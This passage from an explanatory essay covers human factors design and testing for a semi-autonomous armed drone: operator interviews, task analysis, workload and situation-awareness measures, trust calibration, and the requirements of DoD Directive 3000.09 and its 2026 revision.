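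Other people besides the operator and her teammate are worth interviewing. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a typical strike in Ukraine takes three to six people for one drone, including a pilot, someone watching the sensors, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who decides whether to attack. Covering these four roles means interviewing 12 to 20 people for a total of 18 to 30 hours.

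McDermott and colleagues suggest asking people about particular events, such as a time when the system confused them or they missed something important, because general questions tend to produce textbook answers. Their guide also tells interviewers to reassure people that autonomy will not replace them. This may help people speak freely, but it is bad advice if the army hopes to cut the crew, because people may then distrust the next interviewer.

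The practitioners then sort what people said under ten themes, which include whether users can see what the machine is doing, predict it, redirect it and judge when to trust it. From these they write a list of short statements of who wants what and why. One for the drone might be: "As a pilot, I want to see at all times whether the drone can attack by itself, so that I can fly safely over my own troops." To meet that need, designers would move the mode indicator from a menu to the middle of the headset view.

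Task analysis breaks the job into steps and records what the person has to notice, decide and do at each one. For the armed drone, the result might be a timeline in which switching the mode on takes three seconds, confirming the target takes five, and getting an answer about friendly forces takes ten. A drone flying at 25 metres a second covers 450 metres in those 18 seconds, so if it usually loses its signal 500 metres from the target, the operator has to start 950 metres away. If the camera can track a vehicle only from 800 metres, she has 12 seconds, enough for the first two steps but not the third.

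The designers could therefore have the teammate mark an area on a map as clear of friendly forces before the drone arrives. This saves ten seconds, but a friendly vehicle may drive into the area after the teammate marks it. The designers would have to weigh that risk against the cost of a better camera.

Function allocation produces a chart of who does what in each phase. People decide where the drone may attack and whether a vehicle is hostile, the operator steers while the drone tracks, and the drone steers alone if the link fails. Filling in the chart also exposes tasks that nobody has assigned. The European Defence Agency asks what happens if the drone loses track of its target after losing the link. It could look for the same vehicle, look for another or give up. Without the link, the operator can't decide, and a drone that can't recognise its own side should not choose a new target,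 so the designers might have it disarm itself and land. Experts disagree about whether scales of automation help with such choices.

### Requirements, trials, training and reports from the field

Developers need requirements they can test. McDermott and colleagues show how to derive them from general advice, using an automated telescope as an example. The general rule is that operators must be able to redirect the machine's tasks. For the telescope, this means operators need one control to change its scan pattern and another to intervene when it starts to close the dome.

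For the drone, the output would be a list of such statements, each with a pass mark. One might require the headset to warn operators when conditions make tracking unreliable. The agency wants operators to have an estimate of the drone's chance of tracking and hitting the target, in a form that does not distract them. An operator with 12 seconds to act would probably find the word "dust" more useful than a percentage and an explanation, so this requirement would change what the warning looks like. The warning would not appear if the software failed to detect the dust, as with the depot drone in fog.

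In simulator trials, operators fly missions in which things go wrong without warning. The link to the drone might fail while it is over friendly troops, or the tracking box might jump to a friendly vehicle just before the operator confirms the target. Practitioners record the operators' errors and reaction times. If several operators confirm the wrong vehicle, the designers could make the interface cancel the confirmation whenever the tracked object changes.

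A small trial is good at finding common problems but can't show that a rare and deadly one is absent. If 20 operators each face the jumping box once and none makes a mistake, the true error rate could still be as high as about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that it is below 1% would take about 300 attempts without an error.

McDermott and colleagues tried a simpler check, based on their ten themes, on Advanced IMPACT, a prototype for controlling several uncrewed vehicles. Users could see what the software was working on, but it sometimes started a task without showing why. Vehicles with failed sensors also carried on until the operator noticed. The team had planned the check as a questionnaire but recommends an interview instead, because people's answers got shorter and less useful as they went on.

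Practitioners who work on training produce a course and a standard that operators must meet. The agency wants operators to know when to use the autonomous mode and what the drone will do if it loses its target. Training also affects the design, because operators need a safe way to experience a lost link. The designers could add a practice mode that cuts the video at random during flights without explosives. Patriot crews could not practise for the false missiles they later saw, because their trainer could not reproduce them. The course also has to change when a software update changes the drone's behaviour.

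After delivery, practitioners collect incidents and near misses. The operator in the case study has to fly again at once and is unlikely to fill in a form, and evidence that could explain a failure is destroyed with the drone. The designers might therefore have the ground station record her video and controls automatically. After the link failed, though, the only records would be of attacks that another drone could see, and dust or bad weather may hide the ones that went wrong. Practitioners log the problems they find, which might lead the designers to make the dust warning appear earlier.

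### Measuring workload, awareness and trust

The most common measure of workload is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland developed at NASA in the 1980s. After a task, people rate six things: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they think they did. In the original version, they also compare the six in pairs to show which contributed most to the workload, and the final score gives those more weight. Many researchers skip the comparisons and take a plain average.

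The test is cheap and quick, but it relies on people's memory and judgement. An operator who is bored for nine minutes and overwhelmed for one may give a middling score, which hides the overload. She may also remember a flight as easier if she has just heard that it succeeded. Practitioners can reduce both problems by asking about each phase separately, before telling her the result. They can also give her a second task, such as answering calls, and measure how much she slows down, although the extra task adds to her workload.

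Endsley devised the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) to test how well an operator understands the situation. Practitioners stop a simulation at moments the operator can't predict, blank the screens and ask which mode the drone is in, whether the nearest vehicle is friendly and what the drone would do if the link failed now. They then compare the answers with the simulator's record. An operator who is confident but wrong gets a low score, though she might get a high one on a questionnaire about how aware she felt.

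SAGAT needs a simulator, so nobody can use it during a real attack. It also tests what people remember when the screen goes dark, and an operator may know exactly where to look for something without having memorised it. Operators can learn from the questions what to watch for next time. Guessing inflates the scores. If 80% of operators correctly answer whether the autonomous mode is on or off, perhaps only 60% knew, because half of the remaining 40% would guess right.

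Practitioners often measure trust with questionnaires in which people rate how far they agree with statements such as "the system is reliable". Since trusting a machine is not the same as relying on it, practitioners also count how often people use it, but people can use a machine for reasons other than trust. The operator in the case study switched on the autonomous mode mainly because a colleague had lost the link, and may not have trusted the drone in dust at all.

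Neither measure shows whether trust is calibrated unless practitioners also know how well the machine performs in each situation. Suppose the drone's autonomous mode hits 80% of targets in clear air and 30% in dust, while manual attacks hit 50% in both. Two operators each make ten attacks in clear air and ten in dust, using the autonomous mode for ten of the 20. The first uses it nine times in clear air and once in dust, and can expect 12.5 hits. The second uses it once in clear air and nine times in dust, and can expect 8.5. Both rely on the machine equally often and might give identical answers on the questionnaire, so practitioners have to record when people rely on it as well as how often.

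### What Directive 3000.09 requires

American developers of such a drone would have to follow the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which replaced the 2012 directive. It requires interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, for example because they clearly show which actions the operator must perform and which the system will. The interfaces must also give feedback on the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

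The armed services must certify that operators are trained in what the weapon can do and how to use it lawfully. They must also review that training periodically, so that operators and commanders understand the weapon's limits in realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes with it. These requirements go well beyond the training Patriot crews received before 2003.

These requirements apply to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, but the directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from the most demanding check, a review by senior officials. The officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use. In the second review, they must verify that the interface and training work.

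The European Defence Agency writes that AI gives its drone "(full) autonomy". Under the American definitions it would probably be semi-autonomous, because the operator picks the vehicle and the drone only steers towards it. If the designers let the drone look for another vehicle after losing the first, it would become an autonomous weapon and need the senior review. This seemingly minor choice in the function allocation chart therefore determines how much official scrutiny the interface gets.

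The lost link makes other rules hard to apply. The drone can't give its operator feedback. The directive also requires a weapon that can't complete an attack within the intended time and area to stop or request more input from the operator. This drone can't send a request, so it needs a limit that works without a link, such as disarming itself after 30 seconds.

The directive's central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch objects in its *Review 2023 US Policy Autonomy Weapons Systems* (2023) that the directive does not explain what level is appropriate or who decides. Hawley made the same complaint about "positive human control", which air defence units could satisfy in practice by having someone at the controls.

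One reason to keep the general wording loose is that a crew defending a base against 20 missiles can't examine each one as carefully as an analyst choosing a building to bomb. A single definition would be too strict for the crew or too weak for the analyst. But the Pentagon could define the term separately for each weapon, using the measures described above. For this drone, it could require that operators in surprise trials reject nearly all friendly vehicles as targets and know which mode the drone is in, so merely having an officer at the controls would not be enough.

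### The 2026 revision

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes that the Pentagon has said little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell what a revision would change.

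Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth a week later about the risks of a rapid update. He asked how the Pentagon would protect people if it shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the previous update and is less worried. He expects the military to want reliable weapons in any case, but thinks Congress could help by writing the human role into law.

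The directive provides a way to approve weapons that choose their own targets, so an unnamed defence official was wrong to tell NOTUS that under it "a human operator has always been in the loop", at least in the usual sense of that phrase. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted before the 2023 update that the policy never uses the phrase "human in the loop".

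Others want to change the definitions. In *Defining Autonomy*, CSIS argues that the directive should cover software that chooses targets and commands drones, as well as the drones. The rules on interfaces and training would then apply where more of the decisions are likely to be made. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) favours updating the existing definitions.

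Congress may set its own rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that a Senate committee finished on 10 June. The bill would require that people can supervise these systems and intervene or stop them, that controllers get adequate monitoring data, and that the systems keep records of how they selected targets. It would also create a store of reports on failures and near misses, which practitioners badly need. But if the rule on stopping an attack applied to the European Defence Agency's drone after its link failed, it would prohibit the function that makes the drone useful, unless an automatic cut-off satisfied the rule.

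The bill would give the Pentagon's operational testing office more work, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Stricter rules on interfaces will achieve little if there are too few people to run the trials.

### Late arrivals and urgent programmes

McDermott and colleagues write that plenty of guidance has been published on designing machines to work with people, but developers rarely use it for operational systems. General advice is hard to turn into a specification, a problem their guide is meant to solve. Cost is probably another reason, because the company that builds the drone would pay for early interviews, while the army would pay later for the extra training and staff that a confusing interface requires.

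Formal testing can also encourage teams to delay human factors work. The Army Test and Evaluation Command's procedure for analysing how soldiers use computers applies during development testing, when a design already exists. A practitioner who joins at that stage can report that the drone's mode indicator is hard to see, but it may be too late to reconsider whether the drone should have that mode.

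Managers of urgent programmes object that this work takes time. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports on a November memo meant to reform the Pentagon's lengthy approval process for weapons that shoot down drones. Delay can kill people. The soldier in the case study faces a larger force, and her side might lose more people by waiting for a perfect interface than by using a flawed one.

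This objection is stronger against large trials than against early interviews. Engineers can work on the motors and radio during the thirty hours of interviews and the analysis that follows. McDermott and colleagues also suggest shortcuts, such as one-hour interviews and covering only the most important themes. Crews already know how to fly such drones by hand, so an army could issue the drone with its autonomous mode disabled and enable it once operators had passed the trials.

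The directive lets the deputy defence secretary waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need. The rules on interfaces and training would still apply, but the senior officials would no longer have to check that the developers had followed them.

Developers can work quickly and still respond to users' needs. According to CSIS, volunteers began Delta, Ukraine's battlefield software, in 2016 as a digital map for soldiers in the Donbas, then added functions as the troops needed them. CSIS contrasts this with American programmes that started from grand concepts and took years to reach users. Ukraine was also at war and had fewer old systems to connect, so user involvement may explain only part of the difference.

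The evidence that early human factors work is worth its cost comes mostly from individual cases, such as Delta, Auto-GCAS and the altitude indicator that RCA left out of Aegis. But people remember Jaffe's request for that indicator because of what happened later. Engineers must also have made many suggestions that would have cost money and prevented nothing. A fair test would compare similar programmes with and without early practitioners, which is difficult because armed forces seldom buy the same weapon twice.

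The argument from cost is easier to make. Early work does not have to find many faults like a misplaced switch to pay for itself. Moving the switch on a drawing might take a day, but if the army has already issued 10,000 controllers and each takes an hour to refit, the same change takes about five person-years, not counting any retraining.

Human factors work requires someone with authority to act on what practitioners find. The Army had Hawley's warnings about Patriot's automatic mode years before the shootdowns, but made automatic fire the default.
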